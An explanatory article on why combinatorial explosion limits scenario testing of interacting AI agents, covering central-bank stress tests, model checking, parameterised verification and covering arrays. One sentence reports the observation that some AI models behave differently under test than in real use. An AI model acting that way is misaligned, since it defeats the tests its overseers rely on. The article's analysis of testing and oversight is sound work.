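# Combinatorial explosion and the limits of coverage in testing interacting AI systems

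## What is an interaction scenario, and why is coverage in dispute?

Combinatorial explosion is the rapid growth in the number of possible cases as a system gains parts. Two light switches have four possible settings between them, ten have 1,024 and thirty have more than a billion. Software testers have dealt with this problem for decades, and it now affects the testing of AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as sending a payment or placing a trade, with little or no human supervision. Developers and regulators want to know what happens when many agents act on one another, and they usually test this by running the agents, or a simulation of them, through a list of situations. Any list they could run would include far fewer situations than could arise, and how much that matters is in dispute.

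### Scenarios, joint states and coverage

The Alan Turing Institute's short guide *Multi-Agent System Testing* gives examples of what testers look for. Warehouse robots have to share aisles without colliding or permanently blocking one another. Traffic agents, one at each junction, have to keep the way clear for an ambulance even when some junctions' sensors fail. Trading agents should not set off a cascade of failures when prices swing. In each case the tester checks how the group behaves, so it is not enough for a robot to steer perfectly in an empty warehouse.

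A scenario is one specified starting condition and one course of outside events under which a tester runs a group of AI systems, or imagines them running. It can be a full computer simulation or a page of text that bankers discuss. A test's scenario set is the finite list of scenarios it uses.

In a hypothetical case, the ten-agent example, ten banks each run one AI agent to handle their outgoing payments. At any moment an agent is paying, delaying, withholding or offline. Payments fail across the group when six or more agents withhold at once. Real banks fund part of what they pay out from what they receive, so a bank that waits for incoming money keeps other banks waiting too. SUERF's *From prompts to payments*, which describes experiments with an AI agent that manages cash in a wholesale payment system, cites research in which the timing of payments affects the risk of gridlock.

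The joint state consists of the states of all the systems and their shared environment at one moment. For the ten banks, the environment might include the queue of unsettled payments. Without the environment, a joint state is a list of ten entries, one for each bank: bank 1 paying, bank 2 offline, bank 3 withholding, and so on.

Before writing any scenarios, a tester lists the factors that can vary and the values each can take. This list is called the parameter model, and a scenario consists of one value for each factor. The simplest parameter model of the ten-agent example has ten factors, one for each agent's starting state, with four possible values each. A fuller model might add a factor for a rumour about one of the banks (present or absent) and another for the day's volume of payments (low, normal or high).

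Testers usually use coverage to express how much a scenario set has tested. A coverage metric is any measure of the form "items exercised divided by items listed", and the list of items is its denominator. The same scenarios can score very differently depending on the denominator. Suppose the tester lists each of the ten agents in each of the four states, which makes forty items. Four scenarios can exercise all forty. In the first, agent 1 is paying, agent 2 delaying, agent 3 withholding, agent 4 offline, agent 5 paying, and so on; in each later scenario, every agent moves on by one state. Coverage is then 100%, but no scenario starts with more than three agents withholding, so the tester may never see payments fail. Measured against all possible joint states, the same four scenarios cover less than 0.001%.

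In that case, the tester missed an emergent failure, which is a failure of the group that no member shows when tested alone. An agent that withholds payments while its bank is short of cash is doing its job, and it would pass any sensible test of its own conduct because the problem appears only when five others do the same.

### Safe agents and safe groups

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) state the premise behind group testing in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." They wrote for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, with support from the Australian government. The paper is about agents that run on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots.

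They name six ways such a group can fail. One agent's unreliable output can become another's input, so that errors cascade. Messages can lose information or go round in loops. Agents can confirm one another's mistakes when someone was relying on them for independent checks. An agent can act on false assumptions about what another agent knows or wants. In "monoculture collapse", agents that run on similar models all fail on the same input. In "mixed motive dynamics", each agent pursues an objective that makes sense for it, but the group ends up worse off. The last two fit the ten banks well. Agents on a common model might all read the same rumour as a reason to withhold, and that decision could be sound for each bank individually.

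The premise is that safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole, and a single counterexample is enough to establish it. The ten-agent example is one, whether or not it is invented. The premise does not establish how often safe agents combine badly in practice, which has to be measured.

Reid and colleagues also limited their 2025 analysis to agents controlled by one organisation. In a follow-up for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort deployments by how much common governance the agents have. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment and accept its rules. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The ten competing banks fall under federated governance,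 because each has its own agent and all are subject to the rules of one payment system. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues warn that failures can arise in federated systems that no single organisation's controls reach. Testing is also harder than it is with one organisation, because no bank has the other nine agents and so none can run the group test by itself.

### The Bank of England's plans

A central bank is better placed because it oversees the whole system, and the Bank of England spent much of 2026 working out how to use that position. The House of Commons Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of taking a wait-and-see approach, and had said that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct, must carry out AI-specific stress tests. Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation in a letter of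 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, but agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis are valuable. She wrote that the Bank was analysing scenarios for AI's effect on the economy and on core financial markets so that its system-wide exercises would cover a wide range of outcomes. It was also adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests.

Of the work described in the letter, a separate strand comes closest to testing interacting agents. The Bank was developing simulation methods with counterparts abroad to learn when AI trading agents would show correlated behaviour, or "herding". For example, agents that react alike might all sell together and make a fall in prices worse. *Project Logos* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, sets out the design of this work. BIS is building a simulated financial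 market with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, in which LLM-based agents act as portfolio managers. The researchers will compare the agents' decisions, under controlled conditions, with those of managers that follow fixed rules, and look for the conditions that amplify or dampen correlation. The project was still under way in June 2026.

Later that month, in *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers, Breeden (2026) linked this work to a type of exercise that the Bank already runs, in which market participants respond to a stress over several rounds and learn of each other's actions as they go. The rounds matter because they allow the exercise to include participants' reactions to each other's reactions. She also raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails, similar to circuit breakers, that would limit or halt trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

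The Bank calls such an exercise a system-wide exploratory scenario, and the next one may be about AI. On 21 October 2026, a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal as *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) cited an unnamed person who said that AI-driven turmoil was among the options under discussion. A second source said that the Bank had not made a decision, and a third said that there were options other than AI. If the Bank chose AI, it would still have to decide what the scenario should cover. Officials worry about herding among trading agents, AI's ability to expose weak cyber defences, and a bubble in AI shares, and a scenario about the bubble would not have to include interacting agents.

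Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes a firmer plan. The Bank confirmed in November that its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test will include a scenario involving frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models. An exercise in December 2026 is to examine how the financial authorities would coordinate their responses to several such incidents at once. Both the test and the exercise concern disruption and recovery, and testing how a population of agents behaves remains the task of Project Logos.

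The Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 80% of the firms that completed the full survey used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, and 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions. About 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The committee was concerned about what happens as the shares with conditional or broad autonomy rise. It accepted that many agents responding to similar information could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each one worked as intended, which is the Gradient Institute's premise applied to banking. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability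 Report* (2026) added that recent incidents had illustrated how difficult it is to control "both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics".

Coverage matters in practice because these exercises use so few scenarios. The current system-wide exercise, on private markets, uses one hypothetical global shock. An industry taskforce has published two cyber scenarios, mentioned in Breeden's letter, to help firms prepare for attackers who use AI. A simulation such as Project Logos can in principle run many more, but someone still has to choose them and say what the results imply about the scenarios left out.

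### The sceptic and the defender

A sceptic about scenario testing can argue that the space of possible cases is too large to test, and that testing agents singly will miss the failures that matter most because these are emergent. Nobody can foresee emergent behaviour, the sceptic can add, so testers cannot know which few scenarios to pick. The strongest version of the argument is that such behaviour is computationally irreducible, meaning that no method finds the outcome substantially faster than running the process itself. On this view, a clean result is evidence only about the scenarios tested. The Alan Turing Institute's guide supports part of this argument. It describes comprehensive testing as infeasible beyond small numbers of agents, but it calls the scenarios that bring out emergent behaviour difficult to anticipate, not impossible.

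The defender thinks the size of the space is a distraction because most of it is redundant. If all that matters to the ten banks is how many agents withhold, it makes no difference which six do, and a huge number of joint states reduces to a handful of cases. Much of the rest would never come up in real use. Testers can also sample the space without testing every case, just as a pollster can estimate the views of millions of voters from a few thousand of them. Breeden's case for scenario analysis supports this side, though she claims less. She values scenarios as a way to understand risks while the path of AI is uncertain, and a scenario can be useful for that even if it covers almost none of the space.

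### Number, resemblance and completeness

The two sides often misunderstand each other because they treat three separate questions as one: how many cases there are, whether the untested cases resemble the tested ones, and whether the list of factors is complete.

Once the tester has chosen a parameter model, they can calculate the number of cases. The simplest model of the ten banks has just over a million joint states, regardless of how well the banks' agents behave.

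Whether one scenario resembles another depends on how the system works. A tester who tries the ten-agent example with one agent withholding, then two, and so on up to five will see payments go through every time, but would be wrong to expect the same with six. A tester who has seen one set of six bring payments down can expect any other six to do the same, as long as the banks are interchangeable, which they are not if one of them handles half of all payments. Breeden noted in her speech that some AI models behave differently under test than in real life, in which case a test may be a poor guide even to the scenario it contains.

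Completeness concerns the factors that the tester left out of the parameter model. Suppose all ten agents run on the same language model, and its developer changes it overnight. The simplest parameter model has no factor for the language model's version, so a tester could run all one million joint states on Monday and have no evidence about how the agents would behave on Tuesday. Such shared dependencies are part of the reason for Project Logos, since BIS expects that common AI infrastructure could make firms' decisions more alike. They have also caused trouble without AI, as in Breeden's example of the faulty software update from the security firm CrowdStrike that disrupted operations in 2024.

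An answer to one of these questions does not carry over to the others. A dozen tests may describe a space of a million cases if it is regular enough, while a space of twenty may leave out the only factor that matters. Sceptics who cite the size of the space as an objection to a scenario set must therefore also argue that untested cases differ from tested ones in ways the tester cannot predict. Defenders who call cases redundant are claiming that those cases resemble one another, and they need evidence for this from the system at hand. Sampling reduces the labour, but a sample drawn from a parameter model will miss whatever the tester left out of the model.

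## How many joint states and interactions are there?

People who say that a group of agents has too many interactions to test can mean any of several numbers. For the ten banks, these range from 45 to about 4.4 × 10²⁴, and the argument for or against testing depends on which one they mean.

### Pairs, groups, joint states and orders

The smallest count is the number of pairs, the two-way relationships a tester might inspect. Each of n agents can pair with n − 1 others, and this counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 for the ten banks. This number grows slowly, since doubling the number of agents only about quadruples it. But payments in the ten-agent example fail when six agents withhold, so a tester could inspect all 45 pairs and find nothing wrong.

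A failure can involve any group of agents. Each agent is either in the group or out of it, so n agents can form 2ⁿ possible groups (subsets). For ten agents that is 1,024, counting the empty group and the groups of one. Of these, 386 contain six or more agents, and any such group can stop payments if all its members withhold.

A joint state specifies what every agent is doing, not just which agents take part, as a subset does. If n agents each have s possible states, there are sⁿ joint states. In the bank example, ten agents with four states each have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, joint states. Six or more agents are withholding in 20,686 of these, about 2%. Each extra agent multiplies the total by four. Adding the fuller model's factors for the rumour (two values) and payment volume (three values) multiplies it by six.

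Joint states are snapshots, and what happens between them can depend on which system acts first. An interleaving is one possible order of the actions of several systems. Suppose one agent performs action a1 and then a2, while another performs b1 and then b2. Four actions have 4! = 24 possible orders, but a1 must come before a2 and b1 before b2, which leaves 4!/(2! × 2!) = 6. For n agents with k actions each, the number is (nk)!/(k!)ⁿ. If each of the ten banks' agents acts three times, there are 30!/(3!)¹⁰ interleavings, or about 4.4 × 10²⁴. That figure is for a fixed sequence of three actions per agent. If each action could be any of four kinds, there would be about 5 × 10⁴² possible histories.

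| What the tester counts | Formula | 10 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | n(n − 1)/2 | 45 | 190 |
| Subsets | 2ⁿ | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Joint states, four per agent | 4ⁿ | 1,048,576 | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| Interleavings, three actions per agent | (3n)!/(3!)ⁿ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁶⁶ |

A simulation that took one second per joint state would run through all of the ten banks' joint states in about twelve days. A computer that tried a billion interleavings a second would need about 139 million years to try them all. Testing every joint state is therefore feasible in this small example, but there are too many interleavings to test unless most of them are equivalent.

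### The behaviours of a single agent

Four states per agent is a drastic simplification, even for agents much simpler than today's. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, counted the possible behaviours of belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which are rule-based. The programmer of a BDI agent supplies several plans for each goal. A plan is a list of actions and sub-goals, and each sub-goal has plans of its own. When a plan fails, the agent tries another for the same goal. In the paper's example, an agent that wants to get home walks to the station, finds that the trains are late and takes the bus.

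The number of ways an agent can reach a goal is the sum of the ways it can carry out each alternative plan. For each plan, that number is the product of the ways to achieve each sub-goal, because the agent must achieve all of them. With two plans per goal, two sub-goals per plan and three layers of goals, the agent has 2⁷ = 128 ways to succeed if it cannot recover from a failed plan. If it can recover, the number rises to 6,332,669,231,104, because any action may fail and the agent may then try the remaining plans in any order. With three plans per goal and three sub-goals per plan, over the same three layers, recovery raises the number from about 1.6 million to about 10¹⁰⁷.

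Winikoff and Cranefield tested their model against JACK, a commercial agent platform, where two small examples produced exactly the 6 and 162 behaviours it predicted. They also counted the paths through a real workflow at Daimler with 57 goals. The workflow had 294,912 successful paths without recovery and between about 10¹² and 3 × 10²⁰ with recovery, depending on how many actions each plan contained. By comparison, an ordinary program without loops that has 62 statements, the same as the number of actions in their smallest example, can have at most about seven billion paths.

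They concluded that testing a whole BDI system is not feasible. This conclusion assumes that adequate testing must exercise every path at least once. Their smallest example contains only 42 plans, so a tester who only wanted to run each plan once would need at most 42 tests. They used the stricter standard because an agent's earlier actions, including failed ones, change the circumstances in which it carries out the next plan. However, they left open the possibility that the paths follow patterns a tester could exploit, in which case most of the trillions of tests would be redundant.

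The number of paths is also a poor guide to danger. When every action has a 5% chance of failing, an agent with three plans per goal, three sub-goals per plan and three layers of goals misses its overall goal 72% of the time without recovery and 0.81% of the time with it. Recovery makes the agent more reliable, but it also produces so many paths that the remaining failures are harder to study, because they are spread over a huge number of paths that seldom occur.

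All these figures are for one agent pursuing one goal. Winikoff and Cranefield deliberately left out parallel activity, whose effect on testing was already well known. Several such agents running in parallel would multiply the count again, by roughly the number of ways their steps can interleave.

### Memory, free text and learning

A BDI agent at least has a finite library of plans, whereas an agent based on a language model makes up its plans as it runs. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, surveyed 262 papers on validating agents and concluded that nobody can enumerate such a system's acceptable courses of action. They accept that testers have long dealt with unpredictable timing and changing environments, but they consider the combination of open-ended actions, interfaces in ordinary language and memory that alters later behaviour to be new, or much worse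 than before.

If each bank's agent remembers its last five states, including the present one, it has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible memories. Ten such agents have 1,024¹⁰ joint states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The number of possible free-text messages grows just as fast. If agents can send ten-word messages from a vocabulary of a thousand words, a single message can take 10³⁰ forms, although most are nonsense.

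Learning changes what an agent does in a given state, so it can make old test results obsolete, just as replacing its model would. An agent that can search the web or write notes to itself has no obvious limit on what its state might include.

These spaces are finite because computers have finite storage, but a tester cannot list them. The practical approach is to sort messages and memories into categories, such as "reports a rumour" or "asks for payment", and treat each category as one value in the parameter model. The tester then counts combinations of categories, and the usefulness of that count depends on whether the categories separate cases that an agent handles differently. For example, a single category for rumours would be too broad if an agent withholds payment when a rumour comes from a central bank but ignores the same rumour from a stranger.

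### Exhaustive search and interchangeable agents

Model checking uses a computer to search every state that a system can reach. The user supplies a finite description of the system and a property it should have, such as "six agents never withhold at once". The program either confirms the property or produces a sequence of steps that violates it. A confirmed property holds throughout the model, including in cases that nobody thought of, but this does not show that the model matches the real agents.

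The main obstacle is size, because a program with n two-valued variables may have as many as 2ⁿ reachable states. This is the usual definition of state explosion (Namjoshi, 1998, *Ameliorating the State Explosion Problem*). *Verification Tools for Finite-State Concurrent Systems* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long) reports that the first model checkers could handle only a few thousand states, but that this limit had risen dramatically about ten years later. By 1998 the best tools could handle programs with up to a few hundred two-valued variables. The ten-bank example needs only twenty, two for each agent's state. On this measure it was already small in the 1990s, and a model checker would find the six-agent failure without anyone having to guess where to look.

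Symmetry reduction makes the search smaller still. If the rules and the property treat all the agents alike, only the number of agents paying, delaying, withholding and offline matters, not which bank is in which state. The checker can then keep one representative of each set of joint states with the same four counts. Each possible set of counts corresponds to a row of ten identical agents with three dividers separating the four states. The row has thirteen positions, and there are 13!/(10! × 3!) = 286 ways to choose the three that hold dividers.

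So a million joint states become 286 cases, 35 of which have six or more agents withholding. If only the number withholding matters, there are eleven cases, from zero to ten. The reduction is greater for larger groups. A hundred interchangeable agents have about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ joint states but only 176,851 cases, which is few enough to test one by one. However, some cases cover far more joint states than others. "All ten paying" covers one joint state, while "three paying, three delaying, two withholding, two offline" covers 25,200.

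The defender's claim that most of the space is redundant is therefore correct for interchangeable agents, but agents are not interchangeable just because they run on the same language model. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) considers agents that share one model but each have their own system prompt (standing instructions), tools and context (the text in front of the model). It shows that a single copy of the model, given each agent's prompt, tools and context in turn, produces transcripts with the same probabilities as separate agents would, provided the settings for choosing words are the same. It follows that two agents on one model are interchangeable if their prompts, tools and contexts also match. They may still write different words on a given run, because only the probabilities have to be equal.

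Differences between the banks increase the number of cases again. If one bank is much larger than the other nine, there are 4 × 220 = 880 cases. If five agents have cautious prompts and five have bold ones, there are 56 × 56 = 3,136. If all ten differ in ways that matter, the number returns to 1,048,576. A tester can therefore handle a few known differences, but someone has to find out which differences matter, and a bank may not want to disclose its agent's prompt.

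Different histories are harder to handle. The tester can include each agent's memory in its state, and copies of one agent then remain interchangeable, because swapping two of them together with their memories changes nothing. But swapping the names of ten agents can merge at most 10! = 3,628,800 joint states into one. For the agents with 1,024 possible memories each, about 3.6 × 10²³ cases would remain. Symmetry reduction works best for large groups of simple agents, whereas ten language-model agents with long memories are a small group of complex ones.

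### Orders that make no difference

Partial-order reduction cuts the number of interleavings to check, much as symmetry reduction cuts the number of joint states. Two actions are independent if both orders lead to the same state and neither action prevents the other. If bank 1 pays bank 2 and bank 3 pays bank 4, the order of the payments doesn't matter. But it does matter if bank 2 needs the money from bank 1 before it can pay bank 3. A model checker that can identify independent actions runs only one order from each equivalent set.

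How much this reduces the number of cases depends on how tightly the agents are connected. If all thirty of the banks' actions were independent, testing one order would be enough. If the banks instead dealt only in five fixed pairs, the six actions within each pair would have 20 possible orders, and the timing of one pair relative to another wouldn't matter. That would leave at most 20⁵ = 3.2 million distinct cases out of 4.4 × 10²⁴. A shared queue that every agent reads before acting would undo much of this reduction, because almost any action could then affect any other agent.

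Whether two orders can be treated as equivalent also depends on the property under test. Suppose five agents are withholding, a sixth is about to start and one of the five is about to stop. Either order ends with five agents withholding, but if the sixth starts first, six withhold at once for a moment and payments fail. A reduction that compared only the final states would discard the order that causes the failure, so a sound method has to distinguish between orders when one violates the property and the other doesn't.

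In *Reductions for Safety Proofs*, Farzan and Vandikas describe a method that searches whole classes of sound reductions for one that makes a concurrent program easy to prove correct, and they report that it works on a diverse set of programs. A tool can analyse the code of those programs, but a language model has no comparable text that would establish that an agent will ignore another bank's payment, so a tester has to enforce that independence by limiting what each agent can see.

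### Can a small group settle the case for a large one?

A market simulation may contain ten agents when the real market will have thousands. Testers would save a lot of work if correct behaviour in small groups guaranteed correct behaviour in all larger ones. In 1998, Namjoshi described checking a system at a few sizes as the usual practice, and said that it closely resembles testing and shares its disadvantages.

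Apt and Kozen (1986) proved in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* that the question is undecidable, so no algorithm can supply the guarantee for every system of this kind. Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues explain in *Decidability in Parameterized Verification* how such proofs usually work. One agent acts as the controller of a simple computer, and n others jointly store its numbers, up to a maximum of n. A group of n + 1 agents can then carry out n steps of a calculation. Deciding whether a group of some size will ever reach a certain state would therefore require deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do in general.

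This result concerns groups of every size at once, so it is not an argument against testing the ten banks. A fixed group of agents with finitely many states can always be checked in principle. The result also does not rule out answering the question for special classes of system.

Some of those classes have a cutoff, a group size such that correctness up to that size guarantees correctness at every larger size. The classic example is a ring of identical processes that pass around a token, where holding the token gives a process permission to act. Emerson and Namjoshi found cutoffs between two and five for such rings, according to Bloem and colleagues. The cutoff depends on the property being checked, not on what the processes do. Checking rings of at most five processes can therefore be enough to verify a ring of a million. Namjoshi used the method to verify, for every size of ring, a protocol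 that keeps two processes from using a shared resource at the same time.

The token in these rings carries no information, and Namjoshi's dissertation shows that the problem becomes undecidable again if the token carries a single bit. Agents that exchange paragraphs of text are far outside the class for which the ring cutoffs hold.

Other cutoffs depend on how agents react to one another. Bloem and colleagues report that if a process has Q possible states and its moves can depend only on at least one other process being in a given state, the cutoff is Q + 2. If moves can depend only on all the others being in given states, the cutoff is 2Q + 1, under some further restrictions. With four states, the cutoffs are six and nine. Allowing both kinds of condition makes the problem undecidable. The rule that stops payments in the ten-agent example fits neither kind because it requires a count of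 six. No group of fewer than six banks could show the failure.

Researchers have since extended the method to more systems. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, established cutoffs for a defined class of multi-agent systems and applied them to a robotic example. Abdulla, Haziza and Holík, in *All for the Price of Few*, detect cutoff points during the search, so nobody has to prove them beforehand. But *Regular Model Checking Approach to Knowledge Reasoning over Parameterized Systems* (2021) notes that most cutoff methods need tuning for each class of systems, and reports no known cutoff for the systems it studies.

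Some methods need no cutoff. Bloem and colleagues describe one that records only how many processes are in each state, the same idea that produced the 286 cases, and lets those numbers grow without limit. It makes the problem decidable for identical processes that interact two at a time, at least for properties of a single course of events. *Environment Abstraction for Parameterized Verification* (Clarke, Talupur and Veith, 2006) develops the counting idea further for systems such as protocols that keep processors' memories consistent. *Symmetric Proofs of Parameterized Programs* (2026) extends proofs to rings whose members share variables with unlimited ranges of values, which the earlier ring results do not cover. Each of these results requires first showing that the system belongs to the right class, and a developer who wants to argue from ten simulated trading agents to ten thousand real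 ones would have to do the same.

### Carrying the methods over to language-model agents

Recent reviews find the difficulty in that first step. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. It found no approach that was sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the meaning of the requirements while also keeping the agent useful. On one benchmark, language models that translated ordinary descriptions into a formal planning language got the meaning right only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. If the translation is wrong, a model checker can search every state and return a result that is correct for the mistranslated problem but may not hold for the original one. The review rates the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low because each rests on one or two studies in narrow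 settings, so these percentages may not hold elsewhere.

Mirto and colleagues similarly judge that methods for verifying older multi-agent programs assume the programs are finite, and that this assumption fails when language models coordinate in an open vocabulary. This is their assessment, not an experimental result. Testers could still apply the methods to only the finite part of the system.

A tool named AgentVerify does this. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes the tool as treating the language model as a source of unpredictable choices inside a finite machine, which is the software that directs the agents. For the ten banks, this would mean assuming that any agent might pay, delay, withhold or go offline at any moment for any reason, so the checker needs no theory of how the model thinks. It would report that six agents can withhold at once even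 if real agents almost never would, so it cannot estimate how likely that is. It could, however, establish whether any sequence of choices would bypass a safeguard, such as a fixed rule in the payment system that releases a payment whenever a sixth agent tries to withhold. The evidence for AgentVerify is still thin, and Dantas and colleagues rate the study behind it as having a high risk of bias.

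Another approach is to design the interaction so that certain failures cannot occur. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) presents a language in which a developer specifies who sends what to whom, and a program then derives each agent's instructions from that specification. The resulting system cannot deadlock, with all the agents waiting for one another's messages, however many interleavings there are. The method does not yet formally handle a model that fails to reply. The proof also does not cover what the models write, so if ten banks used the method, six of their agents could still each decide to withhold.

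## Can combinatorial testing make the list short enough?

Combinatorial testing needs only a parameter model, whereas model checking needs a formal description of the agents, which nobody has for a language model. The tester runs the real system on a fairly small number of scenarios, chosen so that for any few factors, every combination of their values appears in at least one scenario. If a failure requires only a few particular values to occur together, at least one scenario will contain them, even if the tester didn't know which values mattered.

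### A table that covers every pair

Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009), in *Combinatorial Software Testing*, give a small example. A new application has to work on Windows and Linux, on Intel and AMD processors, and with two versions of the internet protocol, IPv4 and IPv6. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 configurations, but four tests include every pair of values:

| Test | Processor | Operating system | Protocol |
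|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intel | Windows | IPv4 |
| 2 | AMD | Windows | IPv6 |
| 3 | Intel | Linux | IPv6 |
| 4 | AMD | Linux | IPv4 |

Readers can check this by hiding any one of the three factors and reading the other two. With the protocol hidden, the rows are Intel–Windows, AMD–Windows, Intel–Linux and AMD–Linux, which are all the possible pairs. An application that always crashes on Linux with IPv4 will crash in test 4. But one that crashes only on Windows with an Intel processor and IPv6 will pass all four tests, because no row combines those three values.

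This table is a covering array, a table of tests in which every combination of values of any t factors appears at least once. The number t is the array's strength. Here t is two, which testers call pairwise testing. The reduction from eight tests to four is modest, but it grows quickly for larger systems. A factory system with 20 controls, each with ten settings, has 10²⁰ configurations, and 180 tests can cover all pairs of settings.

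### Array sizes for the ten banks

There are C(k,t) = k!/(t!(k − t)!) ways to choose t of k factors. If each factor has v values, each choice has vᵗ combinations of values, so an array of strength t has to cover C(k,t) × vᵗ combinations. For the ten banks' agents, with four states each, that is 45 × 16 = 720 pairs of values and 120 × 64 = 7,680 triples.

Each test sets all ten factors, so it covers 45 pairs and 120 triples, which is why there can be far fewer tests than combinations. The number of tests cannot fall below vᵗ, because any t columns of the array must contain vᵗ different combinations and each row contains only one of them. The ten banks therefore need at least 16 tests to cover all pairs and 64 to cover all triples.

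Actual arrays are larger, because some repetition is usually unavoidable. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) includes a pairwise array of 24 tests for twelve factors with four values each. Deleting two columns leaves an array for the ten banks. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Östergård and Stevens, 2019) gives 21 as the smallest possible number of tests for seven such factors, so the smallest pairwise array for the ten banks has between 21 and 24 tests.

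For higher strengths, Colbourn and colleagues list a rule that builds arrays for four-valued factors out of arrays for two-valued ones. Give each state a two-digit code: 00 for paying, 01 for delaying, 10 for withholding and 11 for offline. Then take their twelve-row array, which covers every triple of ten two-valued factors. Use one of its rows for the agents' first digits and another (or the same one) for their second digits, and do this for all 12 × 12 = 144 pairings. For any three agents in any three states, some row has the right first digits and some row has the right second digits, and one of the 144 tests joins those two rows. Squaring the sizes of their two-valued arrays of strengths four, five and six (24, 56 and 116 rows) gives the rest of this table:

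| Strength | Combinations to cover | Lower bound, 4ᵗ | Tests that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 16 | 24 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 64 | 144 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 256 | 576 |
| 5 | 258,048 | 1,024 | 3,136 |
| 6 | 860,160 | 4,096 | 13,456 |

Smaller arrays than those in the last column may well exist.

The strength a tester needs depends on the failure's interaction order, which is the smallest number of factors that must take particular values together for the failure to occur. Payments among the ten banks fail when six agents withhold, whatever the other four do, so the interaction order is six. An array of strength six is certain to expose the failure. It has 13,456 tests, about 1.3% of the joint states. At one second per test, these would take under four hours, compared with twelve days for all the joint states.

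A pairwise array offers no such certainty. Over its 24 tests each agent withholds about six times, so a typical test has two or three agents withholding. Swapping the names of states within a column preserves pairwise coverage, so the tester can relabel the columns to make every agent withhold in one test, without adding tests. But only a tester who already suspected mass withholding would think to do this.

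Adding factors requires few extra tests. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the number of tests grows in proportion to vᵗ log k, where k is the number of factors, v is the number of values each can take, and t is the number of factors in each combination that the tests must cover. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites a formula for the exact minimum when the tests must cover all pairs of two-valued factors. N tests are enough for up to C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉) factors, where ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. Six tests cover ten factors, twelve cover 462, and fourteen cover 1,716.

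When N is even, a simple way to reach this minimum is to fill every column with equal numbers of zeros and ones, so that no two columns are identical or exact opposites. If two such columns had no row with a one in the first and a zero in the second, every one in the first would be beside a one in the second. Since both columns contain equally many ones, they would then be identical, which isn't allowed. The same reasoning works for the other three pairs of values.

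Adding values per factor quickly increases the number of tests, because v is raised to the power t. NIST advises testers to use fewer than about ten values per factor, but considers hundreds of factors no problem and has produced test sets for more than 2,000. Agents that exchange text can easily exceed the advised number of values. If a tester sorted the messages of two agents into a hundred categories each, those two factors alone would require 10,000 tests at strength two.

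### How a generator builds an array

Most testers get their arrays from a program. One widely used family of methods is in-parameter-order, and NIST used one of them, IPOG-F, to produce its published tables of arrays. IPOG starts with every combination of values for the first t factors and then adds the other factors one at a time. For each new factor, it extends the existing rows, choosing values that cover as many new combinations as possible. If some combinations are still missing, it adds rows for them.

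In the four-row table above, for example, the first two factors produce the four rows, and the protocol fits into them without adding any. The next factor to add is the browser, either Firefox or Chrome. If the program puts Firefox in test 1 and Chrome in tests 2 and 3, it then picks Firefox for test 4, because Firefox would cover two new pairs there and Chrome only one. That leaves two pairs uncovered, Firefox with IPv6 and Chrome with IPv4. They cannot share a row, so the array grows to six tests.

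Five tests would have been enough. If test 4 has Chrome, the only missing pairs are Firefox with Linux, with AMD and with IPv6, and one extra test covers all three. So the best choice at each step doesn't always lead to the smallest array. Grömping notes in *Covering Arrays for Practitioners* that some of the 21,964 arrays in NIST's library are substantially larger than their smallest known equivalents. A few unnecessary tests hardly matter when each takes a second, but they do when each is a day-long market simulation.

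Forbidden combinations make the task harder. A payment system might have a rule that two particular banks are never offline together. A generator then has to cover every permitted pair without using the forbidden one. Serra and colleagues point out that finding the smallest pairwise array becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Generators still produce usable arrays by trial and repair, but these arrays aren't guaranteed to be the shortest.

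### The evidence for the interaction rule

The claim that failures have a low interaction order is based on records of past failures, not on mathematics. The most important records are those compiled by Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*. They examined 329 error reports from a large distributed system that NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center was building to handle scientific data, and worked out how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. One condition was enough for 67% of the failures, two or fewer for 93%, and three or fewer for 98%.

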